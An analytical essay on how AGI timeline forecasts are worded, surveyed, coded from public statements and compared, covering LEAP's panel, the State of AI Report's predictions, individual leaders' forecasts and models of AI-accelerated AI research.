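The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Institute then asked panelists to assume that this happens and to say when. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not.

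To find the chance of AGI by 2050, a reader has to multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057 or 2058. The Institute's heading includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which many readers will take to mean even odds by 2050. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so by this calculation they give AGI a 40% chance by 2047.

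All of this treats the panel's medians as one person's answers, but the median probability and the median year may come from different people. An example with three invented panelists shows how much this can matter.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | Median year, if before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2070 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 2035 | 90% | 72% |
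| C | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

Their median probability is 80% and their median year is 2050, as in LEAP, so the shortcut gives 40%. But the median of their actual forecasts for 2050 is 25%. The Institute could avoid this error by multiplying each panelist's answers and then taking the median. Without the individual answers, 40% is only an approximation.

### Vote shares and probabilities

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The Institute asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, they predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Institute reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance"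 of the rapid scenario.

The critic objected in the forum post that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist would write "30%" whether she was 99% sure or only 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario. Similarly, if a forecast gives Joe Biden 55% of the vote, his chance of winning the election may be far higher than 55%. The critic also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The volcanologists will nearly all agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not should answer about 100%, and someone who thinks it slightly less likely than not should answer about 0%.

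The LEAP team member replied that the Institute was relying on intersubjective resolution, in which a group's later judgment settles the question. This makes it possible to pay panelists for accuracy on a question with no objective answer. The team member also defended reading the results as probabilities that a scenario best matches reality, once the report added the words "best matching".

That reading works if a panelist reports the average share she expects and is sure that the whole panel will agree in 2030. Her 23% then does mean a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if she is sure that the panel will split, with 23% choosing rapid progress, she sees no chance that most panelists will choose it. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of a majority for rapid progress from 0% to just under 46%. (At the upper end, just over half the panel chooses it in just under 46% of futures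 and nobody does in the rest.) The critic was right that the probability the Institute reported cannot be derived from the answers.

By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will find the rapid scenario closest to the state of AI in 2030. The Institute made the same change to its announcement on the forum. The critic says that another forum writer, titotal, did much to persuade the Institute.

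The critic also objected that even the slowest scenario was fast. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Some homes have robots that load the dishwasher. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, whom the critic considered optimistic about AI, did not expect such robots until mid-2032. The critic feared that calling so much progress "slow" would raise respondents' expectations, and wanted a scenario in which AI more or less stagnates.

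The LEAP team member replied that "best matching" lets people choose the slow scenario when they expect even less progress, that other LEAP questions cover a wider range, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The critic overstated the case by calling this scenario "nearly AGI or AGI outright", because people in it still make almost all scientific breakthroughs and AI's novels need heavy rewriting. But the objection to the range of options is sound. Panelists who expect stagnation and panelists who expect steady gains both have to choose the slow scenario, and the published result can't distinguish them. To find out how much the labels affected the answers, the Institute would have to give part of the panel a version with a stagnation scenario and compare the results.

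### "AGI 2027"

On 8 October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich published *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the ninth edition of an annual review of the field. It makes nine predictions for the following year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the last one in full as "AGI 2027", which, unlike LEAP's wording, does not give readers a full question to argue about.

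State of AI Report (2026) says on its grading page that every prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The prediction "AGI 2027" names an event without defining it and has no threshold. Its deadline is also uncertain, because Benaich's team grades its predictions in the next annual report. If that comes out in October again, almost three months of 2027 will remain. Nobody can give the prediction a Brier score either, because it has no probability.

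In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) rates how easily an outsider could check each of the nine predictions. He calls four easy. For example, card companies publish their rules, so anyone could check whether Visa or Mastercard had introduced a new one on purchases by AI agents. Two are harder because they predict events that might stay secret, such as the theft of a frontier model's complete weights (the numbers that make up the model). Two more depend on disputed measurements, and he considers the remaining one, "AGI 2027", impossible to grade.

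Lee also gives the case for leaving AGI undefined. The line may be more a declaration for the report's coming tenth year than a measurement, and since nobody agrees on what AGI is, choosing a definition largely decides the date. He thinks one could even call the omission honest. But readers learn very little from a date without a definition, and they will supply a definition of their own. etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, a Hong Kong article on the report, said that the report predicts with great certainty an AGI beyond the broad range of human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the opposite forecast in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*: "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." Without an agreed definition, both forecasters could claim at the end of 2027 to have been right.

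Benaich's team deserves credit for grading itself in public and giving a reason for each grade. The team says it never edits a prediction's wording after publication, but the State of AI Report scorecard shows an exception. In 2023 the team predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The 2024 edition broadened the prediction to include building such a company, and the team graded it a hit. The team graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

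| Prediction made in 2025 | Grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory overtakes American ones on a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 came first in one web-development ranking |
| A major laboratory returns to open models to please the US administration | Hit | Several companies released or promised open models |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | Teams reported discoveries, but experts disagreed about their significance |
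| An AI-driven or deepfake attack triggers a first NATO or UN emergency debate | Partial | The UN Security Council discussed AI risks, but no attack prompted it |
| A film made largely with AI wins major praise and provokes a backlash | Partial | A short film won a public vote and a cinema chain dropped it |
| Opposition to data centres sways certain 2026 elections | Partial | Critics won primaries, but November's results were still to come |
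| The Supreme Court strikes down a Trump order banning state AI laws | Partial | Trump issued an order against state laws, but no such ruling followed |
| A major retailer gets over 5% of online sales through AI agents, and agent advertising reaches $5 billion | Miss | No evidence for either figure |
| An AI-generated game becomes the most watched on Twitch | Miss | No such game was in the top five |
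| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign-policy doctrine | Miss | No country adopted it for the predicted reason |

Half the predictions got partial grades, largely because of their wording. The retail prediction gave clear numbers, so it could be graded as a miss. People could disagree about whether the scientific discovery was "meaningful". The team graded the election prediction before the elections took place. The Supreme Court prediction got partial credit although its central event did not happen. Even one of the hits is doubtful, because the prediction included a motive (pleasing the administration) that can't be proved from a list of new models.

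State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions since 2018, so 48% came true in full. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand. The team says it prefers unlikely events, but it did not attach probabilities, so readers cannot check this.

### A checklist, and one claim rewritten

A publisher can test a draft question against this list before sending it to the panel:

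1. Define the event, and say whether it means technical feasibility, commercial sale or widespread use.
2. State which people the AI has to outperform, on which tasks, in which year's conditions and at what cost.
3. Give a calendar date as the deadline, and don't grade the forecast before it.
4. Name the public source or the judges who will decide. Avoid motives and events that may stay secret.
5. If there are several conditions, require all of them. Give no partial credit.
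6. Ask for a probability if you intend to publish one. If the question is conditional, work out each panelist's overall probability before combining the answers.
7. Offer an option for people who expect little or nothing to change.
8. Give part of the panel a different framing, and publish both results.
9. Keep the wording and the order of questions the same in later rounds, and print everything that respondents saw.

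"AGI 2027" could then become the following question:

> What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that by midnight UTC on 31 December 2027 at least one AI system on general sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 on at least 90% of the listed tasks in each of twenty listed office occupations, at no more than five times the cost of their labor? Seven named judges, who have no job or shares at an AI developer, will vote on 31 March 2028 based on published evidence. The answer is "yes" if at least five vote yes, and otherwise "no".

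The publisher would choose the occupations and tasks at random from an official register and attach the list. She would give half the panel a second version, which asks for the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. A criterion covering twenty occupations is easier to meet than one covering all of them, so she shouldn't compare the result directly with LEAP's 2050. The judges may also be wrong, but respondents will know in advance whose verdict counts. A panelist who thinks this isn't "real" AGI can still estimate how likely it is.

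If the judges vote no, an optimist who answered 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36 and a sceptic who answered 2% gets 0.0004.

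## Turning public statements into dated probabilities

Most laboratory heads and famous scientists won't answer even a well-worded question, so a publisher who wants to include them has to turn their public statements into forecasts herself. Social scientists call this coding. A coder reads each statement and enters it on a form by fixed rules, so that a second person using the same rules would make the same entry. Speakers often leave out the definition, the deadline or the probability, and a coder who fills the gap with her own guess is publishing her forecast under the speaker's name.

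### The coding procedure

1. Find the recording, transcript or essay in which the person made the statement. Use news reports only to locate it.
2. Record the day of the statement, the exact words with the sentences around them, and the milestone as the speaker defined it. If there was no definition, write "none given".
3. Record any probability the speaker stated, and any condition attached to it.
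4. Convert the statement by rules written down before anyone started reading. For example, "by 2030" always means by the end of 2030.
5. Have two coders do all this separately, and publish how often they agreed.
6. Ask the person to confirm or correct the entry.
7. Give the entry an expiry date.

The first step matters because quotations can leave out information. The forum writer jessicata, who compiles a yearly list of AI predictions, quoted someone as believing that a line of research would produce a certain kind of model within six months. The quotation contained no probability, but the person replied with the original text, which gave a probability of about 75% and a deadline of 1 February 2026. Transcripts also need checking, since an error such as "fifteen" for "fifty" would make an entry wrong. The World Economic Forum warns that speech recognition software produced its transcript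 of a conversation with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

A second coder can catch misreadings before publication. jessicata assigned the year 2035 to the research group Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in ten years. A reader pointed out that the ten years begin whenever transformative AI arrives, and jessicata replaced the entry.

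The publisher should correct the coders' rate of agreement for chance. Suppose two coders sort 40 statements into usable and unusable, each calls half of them usable, and they agree on 34. They would agree on about 20 by chance, so they reached 14 of the 20 remaining possible agreements. This ratio, called Cohen's kappa, is 0.7. Some disagreements will arise because the statement is ambiguous. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Readers of jessicata disagreed about whether he meant lines of code or economically useful code, and only Amodei can settle the question.

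### A stated probability: Hassabis

According to TechBullion (2026), a technology news site, Hassabis gives AGI roughly a 50% chance by 2030. This is already a dated probability, but TechBullion doesn't define AGI. Stellar Moments, a site that summarises a Bloomberg interview with him, gives the definition as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. This is a high standard, since he counts scientific creativity among the capabilities still missing. The entry is therefore 50% by the end of 2030 under that definition, recorded with the date of the interview.

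Hassabis has also stated his forecast in ways that are harder to code. Leodex's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he expects AGI by 2030, "plus or minus one year", and The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes him as saying "around 2030". If a coder treated "plus or minus one year" as a 90% interval, she would record him as about 95% sure of AGI by the end of 2031, which is far more confident than an even chance by 2030 implies. When someone has given both a probability and a looser date at about the same time, the coder should use the probability and keep the other wording as a note.

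### An interval: Bengio

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave an interval of 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. To turn this into a probability for 2030, seven years later, a coder has to assume that the remaining 10% divides evenly, with 5% before year 5 and 5% after year 20. The coder also has to assume a shape for the curve between and beyond those points.

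One candidate is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell shape. It can't go below zero, and it has a long tail of late dates. The median is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale:

median = √(5 × 20) = 10 years

On a bell curve, the lowest and highest 5% begin 1.645 standard deviations from the centre, so 3.29 standard deviations separate the two ends of the interval:

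standard deviation = (ln 20 − ln 5) / 3.29 = 1.386 / 3.29 = 0.42

Seven years is therefore (ln 7 − ln 10) / 0.42 = −0.85 standard deviations from the centre. About 20% of a bell curve is below that point, so this is the chance of arrival within seven years.

With an ordinary normal curve, the centre is (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5 years and the standard deviation is 15 / 3.29 = 4.56 years. Seven years is (12.5 − 7) / 4.56 = 1.21 standard deviations below the centre, which gives a probability of about 11%.

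The lognormal is the better choice, because the normal curve gives a small probability to AGI having arrived before Bengio spoke, and because difficult projects run late more often than they finish early. The estimate still depends on how the probability outside his interval is split and on the exact date used. If he had meant 2% before year 5 and 8% after year 20, the lognormal median would be 11.4 years and the seven-year chance would fall to 11%. With an even split, the lognormal chance by the end of 2030, seven and a half years after the middle of 2023, is 25%. An accurate entry would be "roughly 10% to 25%, derived", with the original interval printed beside it.

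It would also be an entry about what Bengio thought in 2023. In January 2026, *Timelines to AGI*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, still listed his interval as "2028 to 2043". The years are calculated correctly, but readers can no longer see when he gave the estimate. The page also lists it under a question about "AGI or superintelligent AI", so readers can't tell which he meant. A publisher should look for a replacement in Bengio's later writing and ask him for one. Until the publisher has a current figure, his place in the panel should stay empty and the 2023 interval should appear only as history.

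For Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, PauseAI gives "2028 to 2053" without a confidence level, so the coder can't settle on one probability. Read as 5 to 30 years from 2023, the range implies a 15% chance within seven years if Hinton was 90% confident in it, and a 34% chance if he was only 50% confident.

### A bare date: Karpathy

TechBullion also reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, placed AGI "a full decade out", but it doesn't give his definition or say when he said it. A decade from the article's publication would be 2036, or 2035 if Karpathy said it in 2025. TechBullion gives 2040 as the HLMI date from the 2023 ESPAI, although the survey's combined figure was 2047, which is another reason to check the original interview.

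Once the coder has the date, she can record 2035 or 2036 as the centre of Karpathy's timeline, but she can't tell whether he meant a median, the most likely year, or simply that AGI isn't close. He also didn't give a spread, so she can't derive a probability for any other year.

The choice of spread has a very large effect. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reconstructs Daniel Kokotajlo's own past views. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which the paper says "maybe" meant a median of 2070. On a lognormal curve, those two figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.6, almost four times Bengio's 0.42. With Bengio's spread, the same 30% would put the median in about 2045. If a publisher applies these two spreads to a median of ten years, Karpathy's chance of AGI within five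 years is either 5% or about 33%. Because that difference comes entirely from the publisher's choice of spread, she should print his central estimate and leave the probability blank.

Lifland and colleagues treat a year stated alone as a median forecast of the middle of that year, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. This rule is reasonable for a chart of medians, as long as nobody reads probabilities off the chart.

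### How a forecast of 2030 became 2034

Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Lifland and colleagues record his median for AGI as 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 in January 2026. On 12 October 2026, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) incorrectly wrote that he had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. The scenario's 2027 was the year that seemed most likely. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so comparing an old most-likely year with a new median shows a delay even if the forecaster hasn't changed his mind.

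The 2034 figure probably comes from a colleague's run of a computer model. The model, released in *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), estimates when AI will reach several milestones. jessicata quotes Eli Lifland's description of a run with every parameter at his own median value. In that run, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrived in July 2034. The model's website showed Lifland's settings by default, and Lifland and colleagues complained in January that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The result wasn't Lifland's own forecast either, because he adjusted the model's output for things he thought it missed. His median for AGI, an easier milestone, was January 2035.

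eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* and Capacity, a telecoms publication, had earlier attached 2034 to superintelligence. So did Voss in the body of the article, under a headline that attached it to AGI. A coder who trusted the headline would have recorded the wrong person's number for the wrong milestone.

The entry would also have been out of date. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their main milestone was the automated coder, which is reached when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. They defined AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

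| Source of the date | Given in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model run with Lifland's settings | 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| Model run with Lifland's settings | 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's median | January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
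| Kokotajlo's median | April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 |

The last date is December 2030 minus the "about 1.5 years" by which the authors say their AGI medians moved. Someone correcting the article could easily make another mistake by replacing 2034 with mid-2028. Kokotajlo's forecast would then seem to have moved by six years, when his date for each milestone had moved by about a year and a half.

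In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) again reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also made their forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, without, for instance, a government slowing it down. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before and that some of them had already been assuming it. A coder has to include that condition in the August entry and should not present the small shift since April as purely a change of mind.

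### Confirmation and expiry

A publisher can't count on newspapers to correct such errors. Lifland and colleagues wrote to the contact address of every publication they had criticised. One replied, denying that anything was wrong. Asking the forecaster before publication is easier and works better, though he may answer with a new forecast. In a comment on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one reader placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He later wrote that this wasn't accurate, mostly because he had thought more carefully and moved towards slightly longer timelines. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

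The publisher should ask the person the question before showing him the coded entry, because seeing its number first would influence his answer. If his answer differs from the entry, she should keep both with their dates and use the newer one. If he doesn't reply, she should mark the entry "unconfirmed".

No single expiry period suits everyone. Kokotajlo's AGI median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, then moved to 2028 in February 2025, to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. A twelve-month limit would have been needlessly short in 2023 and much too long in 2025. Twelve months is still a sensible maximum if a newer statement about the same milestone replaces the old one at once and someone searches for newer statements before each edition. Checking for a newer Kokotajlo forecast takes a minute. In late November 2026, the AI Futures Project's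 list of posts showed no timelines update after 16 August, so the forecast from that date was still current.

### Hedged phrases and people to leave out

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, shows how much work it takes to turn such a statement into a dated probability. Redwood read "we expect" as a probability above 50%. It tentatively read looser phrases that Anthropic and Amodei had used elsewhere, such as "could", as above 25%, and it settled on about 50% overall. It also listed three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to automate, and proposed calling the prediction false if AI obviously could do none of them by the start of July 2027.

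This is careful work on one forecaster, with its assumptions stated openly. Applying the same percentages to a whole panel would be risky, because someone who gives AGI by 2027 a 2% chance and someone who gives it 60% can both truthfully say that it could happen. In 1964 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, proposed fixed meanings for such words, with "probable" standing for 75%, give or take 12 points. His scheme helps writers who have agreed to use it, but a laboratory head talking to a journalist hasn't made that agreement.

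A panel can use a more modest rule:

| Wording | Entry |
|---|---|
| "50% by 2030" | The stated probability |
| "We expect", "probably", "more likely than not" | Above 50%, with no exact figure |
| "A decade away", "around 2030" | A centre, with no probability |
| "As early as 2027" | The early end of a range, with no probability |
| "Could", "may", "possibly" | No forecast |
| "For sure", "zero chance" | Above 50%, until the speaker confirms a figure |

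The last row is there because people exaggerate. jessicata quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2025 that digital superintelligence might come that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". Taken literally, that is a probability of 100%. He may have meant it, but the publisher should ask him before printing it. The coder must also check what the speaker is forecasting. In the same list, the journalist Kevin Roose predicts that a company will *claim* to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, which could happen many years before anyone builds it.

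A publisher should leave a person out of the numerical estimate if his only statements are jokes or are no firmer than "could", if nobody can tell which milestone he meant, or if his last forecast has expired and he doesn't answer. She shouldn't use his employer's forecast instead. Redwood Research attributes Anthropic's prediction to the company, to Amodei and to his co-founder Jack Clark, and notes that many other employees may disagree.

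Leaving people out can also bias the result, just as non-response can in a survey. If five of twelve leading figures have said only that AGI "could" come soon, the median covers only the other seven, whose views may differ from those of the five. The publisher should name the five, quote them and explain why each was left out.

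## Where leading figures and surveys differ on timelines

Leading figures in AI often discuss timelines without attaching a probability to a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the essay, AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years. A coder who relied on Fortune would have recorded a confident forecast that the essay doesn't make. Amodei also presented the phrase as one he had already written in 2024, when it would have meant 2025 or 2026. In September he argued that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), but he didn't say when they would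 reach those levels.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), strongly expects in *An Alien Mind* that the present speed of progress could continue until AI improves itself, but he names no year for AGI. OpenAI's target is a fully automated research system in 2028, according to Arnett (2026) in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The target doesn't show how likely OpenAI thinks it is to succeed, which could be 30% or 90%.

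Pachocki also signed the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others. Clark's entry in the table below comes from this paper.

| Person | Milestone | Position | Stated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Perhaps 1–2 years away, perhaps much longer | January 2026 |
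| Pachocki (OpenAI) | AI that increasingly drives its own development | Likely in the next few years on the current path | September 2026 |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | AI with all the cognitive capabilities of humans | About 50% by 2030 | 2026, in news reports |
| Clark (Anthropic) | AI that completes months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, on "tentative extrapolations" in the joint paper | September 2026 |
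| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median about mid-2029, and slightly earlier since August | April 2026 |
| Karpathy (formerly OpenAI) | AGI, with no definition reported | About a decade away | 2025 or 2026 |
| Marcus (cognitive scientist) | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 | His predictions for 2026 |
| LeCun (formerly Meta) | Human-level AI | No year; scaling up language models won't produce it | March 2025 |
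| Chollet (creator of the ARC-AGI tests) | AGI | No year; the focus on language models has delayed it by 5 to 10 years | 2024 |
| Hinton (University of Toronto) | AI that overtakes people | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | May 2023 |
| Bengio (Université de Montréal) | AGI or superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | 2023 |

The last four entries are older than the twelve-month limit, so they count only as history. Clark's entry comes from a text with 22 authors, so it may differ from what he would say himself.

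### The survey dates compared

Survey respondents at least all answer the same question. The newest survey is a poll by the online publication Cybernews of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes it in detail.

| Group | Asked in | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
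| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| ESPAI, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| 59 leaders in AI safety | February 2026 | AI that could fully automate over 90% of the job roles of 2025 | Median 2033 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | 1–9 October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it already exists |

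The Cybernews figure isn't a date, but the other answers give a rough one. Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years, bringing the total to 46.6%, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years, or between late 2029 and late 2031. With this estimate included, the medians in the table run from about 2030 to 2050.

When each survey was run explains little of this range. ESPAI's answers are the oldest, from 22 months before the Cybernews poll, and many of its researchers may have moved to earlier dates since. But LEAP's experts answered more than a year after ESPAI's and gave a later date. The true gap between the two is wider still, because LEAP's 2050 is a conditional date.

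Who answered probably matters more. The 59 safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk and had agreed to share their answers publicly. Such a group is likely to include few people who expect AGI late. Their dates still ranged from 2027 to 2045, with half between 2031 and 2036.

### What counts as AGI

Twenty-three of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI is already here. That view is reasonable under the poll's definition, since "a wide range" of intellectual tasks could mean programming, mathematics and translation. It would not be reasonable under LEAP's much more demanding definition.

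Pachocki gives a good reason to prefer the looser kind of definition. He writes that AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not match all of them, to be very useful or very dangerous. Someone protecting a power grid from hackers needs to know when AI will be better than people at breaking into computers, whether or not it can also run a law firm. But a firm can't replace an employee with AI that does nine of her ten tasks and fails at the tenth.

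Definitions explain some of the differences between surveys but probably not most of them. The safety leaders' question included physical work, which LEAP's leaves out, and several of the leaders said this had pushed their dates later. One put the effect at one to three years. Their median is still 17 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts, although LEAP's question is harder in other respects. LEAP could find out how much the wording matters by putting the safety leaders' question to its own panel. If the panel's median moved to the mid-2030s, the wording would explain most of the gap, and if it stayed near 2050, the two groups expect different futures.

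### Whether language models can become generally competent

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. Text leaves out most of what people know about the world because writers take it for granted. By age four, a child has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest models get from text, and has used it to learn how objects move and what happens if she pushes a cup off a table. LeCun argues that a system needs this kind of internal model of the world to plan its actions, and that predicting the next word will not provide one.

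Many researchers shared his doubts in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants and accompanied a panel of 24 experienced researchers. According to the technology site The Decoder, the panel found that current systems plan poorly over long periods, can't learn continuously, lack a memory for particular events and have gaps in causal reasoning.

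Results since then have weakened part of this case. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. An automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be hard to argue that language models can't carry out a long plan, at least in mathematics.

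However, mathematics and programming are unusually well suited to training because a model can make a very large number of attempts and a computer can immediately check which ones worked. Chan and colleagues say the key question is how widely this method generalises, and they give biology as a field where progress may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. LeCun's argument about the physical world is therefore stronger than the claim that language models can't plan.

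Researchers who agree that AGI needs a breakthrough can still disagree about when it will arrive. In the Cybernews poll, 54 of the 103 researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said AGI exists already or will within five years. At least 19 must have given both answers, and most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. (For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.) Researchers may also differ about what counts as a breakthrough. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger scale, so he might consider something mere scaling that a sceptic would call a new method.

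A fair test of LeCun's position would be a job with slow and ambiguous feedback, such as running a biology project for six months. His position would be very hard to defend if a language model did this well and got better with experience. He would have been largely right if models in 2029 could prove any theorem but still needed constant help in the laboratory.

### Whether AI research by AI compounds

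Kokotajlo allows only about a year between AI that can replace a company's programmers and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, because he expects the first kind of system to speed up work on the second. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could start an "intelligence explosion". Someone who doubts this speedup will expect progress to continue at about its present pace, or to slow as the easy discoveries run out.

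Chan and colleagues set out the question in a simple model. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labor:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labor. Then E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

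Chan and colleagues use a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

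These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, with lower ends of 0.73 and 0.38. At r = 0.73 and the same β, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take roughly eight years. The historical data also come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

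The model also ignores bottlenecks. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need more and more computing power as models grow, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments do. Training runs can take three months or more. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them, and shows that improvements in efficiency alone eventually stop helping because of the tasks AI can't do. For example, if AI does 90% of the work instantly and people still need as long as before for the other 10%, research can go at most ten times faster.

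Reports from the companies can support either side. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic also says in its stock market prospectus that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). At OpenAI, however, more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once, Fortune (2026) reported in September. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents.

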